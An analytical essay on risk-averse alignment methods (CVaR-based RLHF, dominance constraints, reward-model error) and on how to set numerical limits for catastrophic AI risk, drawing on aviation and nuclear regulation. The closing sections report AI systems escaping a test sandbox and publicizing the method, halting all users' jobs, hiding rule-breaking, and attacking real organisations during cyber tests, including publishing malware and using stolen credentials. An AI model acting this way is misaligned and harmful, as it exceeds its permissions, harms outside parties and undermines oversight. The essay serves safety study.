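Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores helpfulness and harm separately instead of combining them in a single reward. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

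Because costs can be negative, a limit on the average cost lets good answers offset bad ones, as Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Suppose the limit is −10, and one model gives 99 harmless answers that cost −12 each and one very harmful answer that costs 100. Its average cost is −10.88, so it passes. A second model whose answers all cost −9 fails, although it never does anything harmful. A limit on the 1% CVaR would instead favour the second model, because its worst answer costs −9 and the first model's costs 100.

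### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the average reward in RLHF with CVaR. In each training round, the language model writes 128 answers and a fixed reward model scores them. The algorithm then updates the language model using only the lowest-scoring answers.

Training on only the worst answers from the start would give the model too few successes to learn from. The algorithm therefore uses all 128 answers for the first 30 rounds, then gradually drops the best ones until only the worst share α remains. In a task based on film reviews, α was 40%, so the number of answers fell from 128 to 52. It stayed above 52 until about the last ten of 194 rounds, so most of the training used more than the worst 40%.

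The main experiments used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The model had to continue film reviews positively, and to continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. In the two toxicity tasks, a higher score means less toxic text.

| Task | Score on the worst prompts, ordinary RLHF | Score on the worst prompts, CVaR training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
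| Web text | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The improvement on film reviews is the least certain because the standard deviations across three runs were 0.37 and 0.51. A single run on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, raised the score from −1.51 to −1.11.

These figures are averages over the most negative or toxic prompts, so they do not measure the worst answers. A model could improve its average on hard prompts and occasionally write something terrible. CVaR training also raised GPT-J's average over all prompts from 1.01 to 1.24, so it did not sacrifice average performance to protect the tail. The gain may come simply from devoting more of the training to difficult examples.

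The study measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a fixed sample of text a lower probability, but did not test helpfulness to a user. On film reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4, and smaller values of α tended to raise it further. One example suggests that the training encouraged positive text even when it made a review contradict itself. A prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The CVaR-trained model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which the reward model scored at +0.69, compared with −1.50 for the continuation from the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

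### Comparing whole distributions of cost

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim for first-order stochastic dominance, a stronger condition than a lower average cost or a lower CVaR. A model meets this condition if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. For example, if each model gave 100 answers and both lists of costs were sorted, the model's cost would be no higher than the reference's at any position. A model that met this condition would be at least as good as the reference by every spectral risk measure.

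Dominance is difficult to train for directly, so their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a substitute. It maximises the usual reward minus the KL penalty, subject to

∫ w(q) × (reference cost at q − new cost at q)₊ dq ≥ κ, for q from 0 to 1

The weights w(q) come from a spectral risk measure, and κ is the required improvement. The formula adds up the quantiles that have improved and ignores those that have worsened.

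This does not guarantee dominance. Suppose the reference model's answers all have a cost of 0 and κ is 10. A new model's answers have a cost of −12 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so the new model passes, although its worst answers are far worse than the reference's. Its average cost is −1.88, which would fail a limit of −10 under Safe RLHF. With weights for the worst 10%, the improvement is 10.8, so the new model still passes, although its 10% CVaR is 89.2, compared with 0 for the reference.

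Chittepu and colleagues prove the relation behind this example:

reduction in spectral risk = weighted improvement − weighted worsening

The RAD constraint guarantees a reduction of κ in spectral risk only if nothing gets worse. The RAD paper acknowledges that the substitute does not certify dominance by itself, but expects the worsening to shrink to almost nothing as training proceeds. The paper's relation also implies that directly limiting the spectral risk would be stricter than the RAD constraint, because the improvement can never be smaller than the reduction in risk. Requiring the worsening to be zero would enforce dominance, at least on the sampled answers.

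The training algorithm has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. The algorithm estimates the quantiles of the new model's costs and compares them with the reference's. It treats the comparison as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, and smooths it so that small changes in cost have gradual effects.
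3. Each answer earns a bonus for every quantile at or above its own cost, so answers with low costs earn the most. The algorithm adds the bonuses to the reward and updates the model.
4. If the improvement is still below κ, the bonuses become larger.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. The paper's α of 0.9 is a confidence level, so its CVaR covers the worst 10%. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model classified as safe. It also shows results on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two models' answers.

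| Training | Judged safe | HarmBench against Safe RLHF (win / tie / lose) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

RAD with CVaR weights had the highest share of safe answers and a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost. Its advantage on HarmBench was small compared with the variation between runs. The CVaR, VaR and linear versions all scored lower than Safe RLHF on the reward model's measure of helpfulness. The power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and did better on HarmBench. Their caution is fairly mild, since they give the very worst outcomes only about three times the average weight.

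These tests count how many answers are safe or less harmful, so a mildly rude answer can count as much as a dangerous one. The first column also relies on the cost model used to guide training, which makes it weaker evidence than HarmBench.

### An adjustable tail fraction

A developer who trains a model at one value of α must retrain it to change that value. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to take α as an input, so an operator could choose more caution for medical advice than for creative writing.

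Their objective is to maximise the CVaR of reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over prompts and over a range of values of α. The tail consists of the worst answers to each prompt, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts. Because the objective averages over prompts, good tails on some prompts can offset a very bad tail on another.

The algorithm uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, turned round for rewards. In each round it draws eight prompts, each with a value of α, and writes 32 answers to each prompt. A small neural network predicts the threshold η below which the worst α share of scores should fall. If G is an answer's reward minus its KL penalty, the answer receives a training score of

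η − (η − G)₊ / α

Suppose η is 2 and α is 0.1. Answers with G = 5 and G = 3 both score 2, while an answer with G = 1 scores 2 − (2 − 1)/0.1 = −8. The algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. It also lowers η if too many answers have G below η and raises η if too few do.

To make the model respond to α, Liu and colleagues add five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. A small network mixes these adjustments according to α. For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

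Training used α values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and testing used mainly the values in between. The tasks used film reviews, toxic web text and a set of harmful requests. The next table gives Pythia-70M's scores on the harmful requests, where the score is the negative of the cost model's output.

| Training | Average score, worst 20% of answers | Average score, worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
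| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| None, but the prompt describes the desired α | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method at α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| The same method at α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| The same method at the α tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each α, and the results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When another language model judged the answers, the separately trained models won 49% to 56% of comparisons, depending on the task and α.

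However, the model trained at 10% did almost as well on the worst 80% of answers as a model trained for that range. If caution lowers scores so little, there is not much reason to adjust it. The usual reason is that caution makes answers less helpful, but the main comparisons do not measure helpfulness. Llama's adjustable version scored 8.68 on the worst 20%, barely more than the 8.54 of Pythia-70M, a model less than a hundredth of its size. A model that small can rarely give a useful answer, so a high score is weak evidence of usefulness.

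Liu and colleagues give no rule for choosing α and report that no field using CVaR appears to have an accepted one. They warn that users could choose an α that makes the system less cautious, and recommend that operators of high-stakes systems restrict α to a tested range and record the choices.

### The tails in these experiments are wide

None of the three methods used a tail fraction below 10%.

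| Method | Tail fractions used in training |
|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40% (film reviews), 20% (Wikipedia comments) |
| Chittepu and colleagues, CVaR version | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues | 10% to 90% |

Agent B has a higher CVaR than agent A only when α is below 1%, so training at 10% would treat A's small errors as the more serious problem.

A much smaller α would be difficult to use. With 128 answers in a round, an α of 1% would leave only one or two to learn from. The film-review training produced about 25,000 answers, so an error that occurs once in a million answers would have had only a 2.5% chance of appearing. Liu and colleagues' training produced about 2.6 million answers, enough to expect two or three such errors. But α was never below 10%, so CVaR would have given those errors at most ten times their ordinary weight.

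These methods are therefore better suited to harm that occurs in a few per cent of answers, such as toxic language, than to very rare catastrophes.

### When the reward model is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the scores are accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty protects against errors in them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper represents the reward U as the true utility V plus an error X.

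Their first theorem concerns a reference model whose rewards have a heavy upper tail. For any target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some other model reaches the target average reward within the limit. The proof takes a high threshold t and raises the chance of a reward above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, because c/t × t = c. The required KL is approximately

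(c/t) × log((c/t) / original chance of a reward above t)

The table uses c = 100 and compares a heavy tail, where the original chance is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New chance of a reward above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 | about 100 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.003 | about 100 |
| 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.00004 | about 100 |

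With the heavy tail, the model can gain 100 units of reward while hardly changing its behaviour. As its KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero, the two models become almost the same. If true utility is light-tailed, the average utility then returns to the reference model's level, however high the reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a language model can implement such a policy when the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in RLHF.

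The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL are more likely to both grow, which could allow real improvement. They worry more about training that caps KL or adjusts β to keep KL near a target (Chaudhary and colleagues used a target of 6), because they think it is likely to bring almost no gain in utility if the error is heavy-tailed.

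The outlook is better if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed. An extremely high reward is then unlikely to come from error alone, so selecting for reward also selects for utility. If utility also has no upper limit, its average under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This result requires the error to be independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is always 0 otherwise. Both tails are light, and the reward is right on average at every level of utility. But reaching a reward of 10 through utility alone takes a utility ten standard deviations above its mean, while reaching it mostly through error takes an error only about five standard deviations above its mean. Selecting for extremely high rewards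 therefore mostly selects errors, and average utility levels off at about 1 instead of growing without limit.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

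Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts that Starling scored too highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only a few hundredths of a point in reward. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. The measurements are also of the reward rather than its error, and they think the error probably depends on utility in practice. This would explain why other researchers have found that too much training against a reward model makes answers worse even when its scores are light-tailed.

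Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it would also hide the largest gains and losses in domains where these really are heavy-tailed, such as financial trading.

### Small average errors and large regret

A reward model can also be accurate on average and still lead to a very bad policy. Suppose it correctly scores every harmless answer 0 but gives +1 to agent B's catastrophic answer, which has a true value of −10,000. If the catastrophic answer makes up one in a million test answers, the average error is about 0.01. A language model that maximised this reward without a penalty would give the catastrophic answer every time, with a regret of 10,000 units.

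Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently small average error in a reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of test data on which a reward model can reach that error and still permit a policy with high regret. The test data describe what the language model did before training, and training changes its behavior. They found that similar problems remain when developers add a penalty such as KL divergence.

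The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the value that Chittepu and colleagues used, a lead of 1 point in the example multiplies the catastrophic answer's probability by about 22,000, raising it from one in a million to about 2%. If the reward model overrated the answer by another point, its probability would be 99.8%, so even a small error that is not heavy-tailed can make the catastrophic answer almost certain.

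Real training might never reach this optimum, because reinforcement learning mostly reinforces answers the model has already produced, and an answer with a one-in-a-million chance may never appear. The danger is greater if the reward model also overrates milder, more common answers of the same kind, since training on those could gradually make the catastrophic one more likely.

### A catastrophe with a high score

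CVaR training focuses on the answers that the reward model scores lowest. Suppose ten answers to a prompt include two rude ones that score −3, seven ordinary ones that score between 0 and 1, and one that would cause a catastrophe but scores 2. With α = 20%, the tail consists of the two rude answers, so the model learns to be more polite, but training does not correct the catastrophic answer. Reducing α to 10% or 1% would not help, because the tail would still contain only low-scoring answers, and the catastrophic answer has the highest score.

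CVaR has one advantage over the average here. Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm drops the highest-scoring answers, and Liu and colleagues' gives every answer above the threshold the same training score, so neither gives extra credit for an extremely high reward. A policy like the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which gets almost all its reward from very rare outputs, would therefore gain little or nothing in CVaR.

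Training that makes low-scoring answers less likely must make other answers more likely. On a difficult request where most answers score badly, a catastrophic answer that reliably scores 2 would raise the CVaR, so training would favour it. RAD has the same weakness if the cost model gives a catastrophic answer the low cost of a harmless one. That answer then earns the largest bonus and counts towards the required improvement.

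Liu and colleagues suggest having people score a set of answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. This would move a catastrophic answer into the tail if the people scoring it recognised it as harmful. But their tests used 64 answers per prompt, so an error that occurs once in a million answers would appear in only about one set in 16,000.

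## The probability of catastrophe

A catastrophe is an irreversible loss beyond a stated threshold, and catastrophe probability is the chance that an agent causes at least one over a stated period. This is often what people most want to know about an AI system, and it doesn't require them to decide exactly how bad the catastrophe would be. But a figure such as "one in a million" means little without a stated event, threshold, period and amount of use.

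Changing the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe can reverse the ranking of two agents. For example, agent A loses 1 unit on a tenth of its tasks, and agent B loses 10,000 units on one task in a million. The table does not yet account for whether a loss is reversible.

| Smallest loss that counts | A's chance per task | B's chance per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | One in a million |
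| 2 units | 0 | One in a million |
| 10,000 units | 0 | One in a million |
| 10,001 units | 0 | 0 |

The probability of catastrophe also depends on whether the threshold applies to a single error or to the total loss. Over a million tasks, A is almost certain to exceed a total of 10,000 units, while B has a 63% chance. If only irreversible losses count, A cannot cause a catastrophe, because people can correct its errors.

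Analysts must also decide when to attribute a disaster to the agent. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's command did so much damage only because of how people had set up the surrounding systems. Counting any harm an agent contributes to will give a higher probability of catastrophe than counting only the harm it causes alone.

The period and the amount of use matter because small risks accumulate. A popular service could complete in a day the million tasks that would take a small one a century. An agent can therefore exceed a yearly limit on the probability of catastrophe as its use grows, even if its risk per task stays the same.

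### Baseline and orthogonal value

For familiar kinds of accident, the threshold for a catastrophe can be a number of deaths or a sum of money. A threshold is harder to choose in a general theory of AI agents, where the only scale is reward. Marklund and colleagues solve this by measuring an agent's performance against two reference values.

Baseline value is the expected return when nobody deploys the agent, and it serves as the dividing line between good and harm. Orthogonal value is the expected return of a sequence of states unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, the states must be statistically independent of the designer's true reward function and follow the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

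The present world suits its inhabitants much better than an arbitrary one would, partly because people have shaped it and will go on doing so, and partly because they evolved to fit it. (They need oxygen, for example, and the air contains it.) The gap between baseline and orthogonal value represents everything they would lose if the world no longer suited them. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

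V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

where η (eta) is a number from 0 to 1. If the baseline is 60 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent with an expected return of 30 is 0.5-catastrophic, because it undoes half of the benefits. The condition makes sense only if the baseline is the higher of the two values, which Marklund and colleagues expect in all realistic cases.

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. One randomly chosen square is the best position and another is the worst, and the reward at any position depends on its distance from each. People have already brought the state close to the best square, and without an agent it moves one square closer on 80% of steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0 because a position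 chosen without regard to the best and worst squares is equally likely to be near either.

A Minecraft example is meant to show why orthogonal value can be called catastrophic, since an average position on a grid doesn't seem like a disaster. In the example, a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each filled with one of 440 materials. Leaving out some standard code, a program of 12 symbols can describe a completely random arrangement of the cells, which would almost certainly contain no houses or parks. Some other distribution may be simpler still, but a program that reliably produced a desirable city would have to describe the city's features, and 12 symbols are almost certainly too few for that. The simplest distribution, whatever it is, would therefore almost certainly not preserve the city.

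By the same reasoning, orthogonal value is far above the worst case, because a program that short could not describe the city of giant spiders either. This fits the kind of harm that Marklund and colleagues compare to cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but much less so than deliberate torture would be.

Marklund and colleagues also considered using the value of an agent that acts at random. In Minecraft, such an agent would hardly affect the city, so its value would be only slightly below the baseline, but in other environments random actions could be ruinous. An earlier version of their definition used a highly capable agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences. They dropped it because its value depends on what such an agent would do. That was sensible, since people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about how such an agent would behave.

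The definition's main weakness is that nobody can calculate orthogonal value for the real world. The Minecraft argument is also informal, and it excludes programming languages contrived to make a good city easy to describe. Users must choose η themselves, and most real disasters would lie near the bottom of its range. If value were proportional to the number of people alive, for example, a disaster that killed a million of the world's eight billion people would have an η of only about 0.0001.

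### From expected performance to single outcomes

The η-catastrophic condition applies to expected return, so it does not give a probability of catastrophe. Suppose again that the baseline is 60 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent earns 80 with probability 99% and destroys everything, for a return of 0, with probability 1%. Its expected return is 79.2, well above the baseline, so it is not catastrophic to any degree. That 1% probability would have to rise to 25% before the expected return fell to the baseline, and to 62.5% before the agent became 0.5-catastrophic. By contrast, an agent that always earns 45 is 0.25-catastrophic, although it never destroys everything.

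The two reference values can still provide a threshold for single outcomes. An analyst could choose η, convert it into a return, and find the chance of doing no better than that:

catastrophe probability = chance that return ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

With η = 0.5, the threshold is a return of 30, so the catastrophe probability is 1% for the first agent and 0 for the second.

The baseline is an average, and the world without the agent could also suffer a disaster. If the chance of a return of 30 or less is 2% without the agent and 2.5% with it, the agent has added half a percentage point. The total chance would exceed a 1% limit, but the increase would not. An agent that helped to prevent pandemics might even reduce the total chance while creating a new risk.

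The discount factor also replaces the period in setting how far ahead losses count. At 0.9 per step, a loss 50 steps from now has only about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. A disaster that the agent set in motion today would therefore barely reduce the return if it happened much later.

### What a limit on probability leaves out

A regulator might allow losses of 10,000 units or more on at most one task in a million. Capping the probability of a loss above some threshold at α is the same as requiring that value at risk (VaR) at α not exceed that threshold. A limit on catastrophe probability is therefore a VaR limit with a very small tail fraction, and it has the same defects.

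| Agent's only possible loss | Chance per task | Average loss per task | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | One in a million | 0.01 | Yes |
| 10 billion units | One in a million | 10,000 | Yes |
| 9,999 units | One in 100 | About 100 | Yes |

The limit treats the first two agents alike, although one could do a million times more damage than the other. The third agent passes because its catastrophe probability is 0, but its average loss is 10,000 times that of the first. A developer subject to this limit would have a strong incentive to argue that a disaster fell just short of the threshold.

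The probability of catastrophe doesn't reflect how far harm exceeds the threshold. This matters a great deal if the threshold is a few deaths, but less if it is human extinction, since little could be worse. The measure also leaves out harm just below the threshold, which is a problem in both cases.

### Frequency–severity curves

A frequency–severity curve does not need a single threshold. For every level of severity, it gives the frequency of losses at least that large. Here are some points on the curves for agents A and B if each carries out a million tasks a day.

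| Loss of at least | A, times per day | B, times per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 100,000 | 1 |
| 100 units | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 units | 0 | 1 |
| 10,001 units | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss is the area under the curve, which is 100,000 units a day for A and 10,000 for B. The maximum loss is the largest severity with a frequency above zero. If losses occur independently and f is the frequency at the chosen threshold, the catastrophe probability is 1 − e⁻ᶠ, or 63% a day for B with a threshold of 10,000 units.

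Regulators can draw a limit line and require the whole curve to stay below it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the idea's long history in nuclear safety. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested that the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. The reactor company General Atomic later proposed a line based on what insurers would cover. It allowed an accident costing $300 million about once in 100,000 years, and an accident ten times as costly had to be ten times rarer. Frequency multiplied by damage was therefore about $3,000 a year everywhere on the line.

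Under a line like this, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, proposed giving large accidents slightly more weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 deaths, and an accident with ten times as many deaths would have to be about 16 times rarer.

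When two agents' curves cross, as A's and B's do, the curves alone do not show which agent is worse. To rank them, someone still has to choose a limit line or a set of weights. Drawing a curve also requires an estimate at every severity, and evidence is scarcest for catastrophes.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has a stepped limit line. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recommends the following limits for failures of aircraft systems.

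| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

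The last figure came from accident records. Regulators started with about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic system failures, so they limited each to a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

The limit applies to each type of failure separately, and the chance that a failure within the limit ever happens grows with the size of the fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening at least once. The FAA also states the goal in words, which is that the failure is not expected to occur during the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of that type.

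Manufacturers can't normally meet the standard with a calculation alone, because the FAA considers the assumptions and data behind such calculations too uncertain. The FAA also adds a worst-case rule to the probability limit, requiring that no single failure should cause a catastrophe. It accepts improbability as an excuse only in very narrow circumstances. For some emergency equipment, the FAA sets no probability limit because evacuations vary too much for anyone to estimate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

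The NRC instead compared nuclear risks with the other risks people face. Under its 1986 policy, an average person living near a nuclear plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit is one in 2 million. A similar objective limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC notes that the policy statement was not a regulation, although it influenced later regulatory decisions.

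An earlier version also included an objective for the reactor itself, which was that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per year of operation. The NRC left this out of the 1986 statement. For 100 reactors exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one core melt in 30 years would be about 26%. Yet the 1986 statement also aimed for reasonable assurance that no severe core-damage accident would happen at any US plant. Even if every reactor meets its limit, the risk across the country can be much higher than the national goal allows, and the same would be true of limits for individual AI agents.

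### What AI developers and the EU have set

AI developers tend to define the harm they want to avoid and the capabilities that would make it possible, but not how high a probability of that harm they would accept. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability levels, but it does not set a maximum probability of severe harm.

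The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets no numerical limit on risk. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to define their own risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words.

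Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives an overall rating for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The rating is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It concerns the risk that the model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to later harm, and it rests on a simple division:

chance of harm = chance that the model attempts a harmful action × chance that the attempt succeeds

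Anthropic assesses the first factor mainly by testing the model and observing its behaviour, and the second by examining its own monitoring and security. It then considers six ways the model could cause trouble, such as undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself to outside computers. These are intermediate events that could lead to a catastrophe, much as a core melt could lead to deaths. Anthropic rates the reasons for reassurance about each one as "weak" or "moderate", but it doesn't put a number on either factor.

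The report contains one relevant number. Anthropic concentrates on actions that could greatly raise the chance of major harm from future AI systems, and a footnote gives an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example. This figure describes the size of effect that concerns Anthropic and is not a limit on risk. It also has no baseline, so a 50% increase could take the chance from 0.1% to 0.15%, or from 10% to 15%.

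### Should AI have a numerical limit?

The best argument for a number is that words such as "very low" can hide large disagreements. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in 100 and another one in a million, and neither could show that a developer had broken a promise to keep the risk very low. With a numerical limit, developers would also have to account for scale, since an agent with ten times as many users needs about a tenth of the risk per task to stay within the same yearly limit. In 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main basis for a decision, but still thought numerical goals would be useful yardsticks for that judgement.

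Opponents can reply that AI lacks the kind of evidence that supports the aviation figure. Aircraft engineers can test parts separately, and they have decades of accident records. Nobody can divide a language model into components with known failure rates, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. A precise figure for AI might therefore look more scientific than it is. Developers could also choose assumptions that keep their estimates under the limit.

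The probability of intentional harm is also hard to estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A misaligned AI system that waited for a good opportunity would be more like a saboteur than a part that fails at random, so a probability based on random failures could be far too low.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that limits on risk are better founded in principle than limits on capability but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on the capability limits in practice. This seems reasonable as long as companies publish the figure they set for acceptable risk. Otherwise outsiders can't judge whether the capability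 limits are strict enough.

Aviation's experience supports using a number but not relying on it alone. A developer could state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept, publish its estimate with a wide range, and also require that no single mistake by the model or its operators could cause a catastrophe. That requirement would be useful even if the estimate were badly wrong.

### A better-aligned model with a greater risk

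Claude Mythos Preview shows why the frequency of misbehaviour is not enough to measure risk. In the system card, its published account of how it tested the model, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Anthropic also thinks the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic explains this with an analogy to mountain guides. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder, more remote climbs. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly. Its work is often harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people are tempted to give it more freedom and check it less because it is useful.

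For example, suppose an old model misbehaves on one task in 10,000, with a loss of 1 unit each time. A new model misbehaves on only one task in 100,000, but the loss is 50 units. The new model misbehaves a tenth as often, yet its expected loss per task is five times as high. If people also give it four times as many tasks, the total expected loss is 20 times as high. If the threshold for a catastrophe is 10 units, only the new model can cause one.

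The incidents Anthropic reports fit this pattern. A tester told an earlier version of the model to escape from a closed test computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another version stopped every user's evaluation jobs when a researcher wanted to end only one. Some versions tried to hide rule-breaking, although Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. There were a few dozen significant incidents in all, nearly all with earlier versions. Anthropic saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final model.

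The claim that the model posed more risk than its predecessors is a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic can count misbehaviour, but it gives no estimate of how much worse the rare cases could have been. Its tests do provide some indirect support for caution. Anthropic spent 24 hours looking for signs of misalignment before allowing the model to work as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model.

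### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

Later in 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

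Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models attacked real systems during evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. In the hour or so before PyPI removed it, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and kept going after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

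In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented this, and it eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic had replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

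How rare such behaviour appears depends on what Anthropic counts.

| Where Anthropic looked | Runs with an attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Wider search of about 481 million transcripts | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |
| Later simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 only | – | 82% |

The first two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work. Four of the seven runs involved the same model attacking the same company, so those four are not independent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests of Mythos 5. The count does not include that incident.

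An average score would have made the attacks easy to miss. If testers had scored each of the 141,006 runs 1 for attacking a real organisation and 0 otherwise, the average would have been about 0.00004, and the models would have looked more than 99.99% safe.

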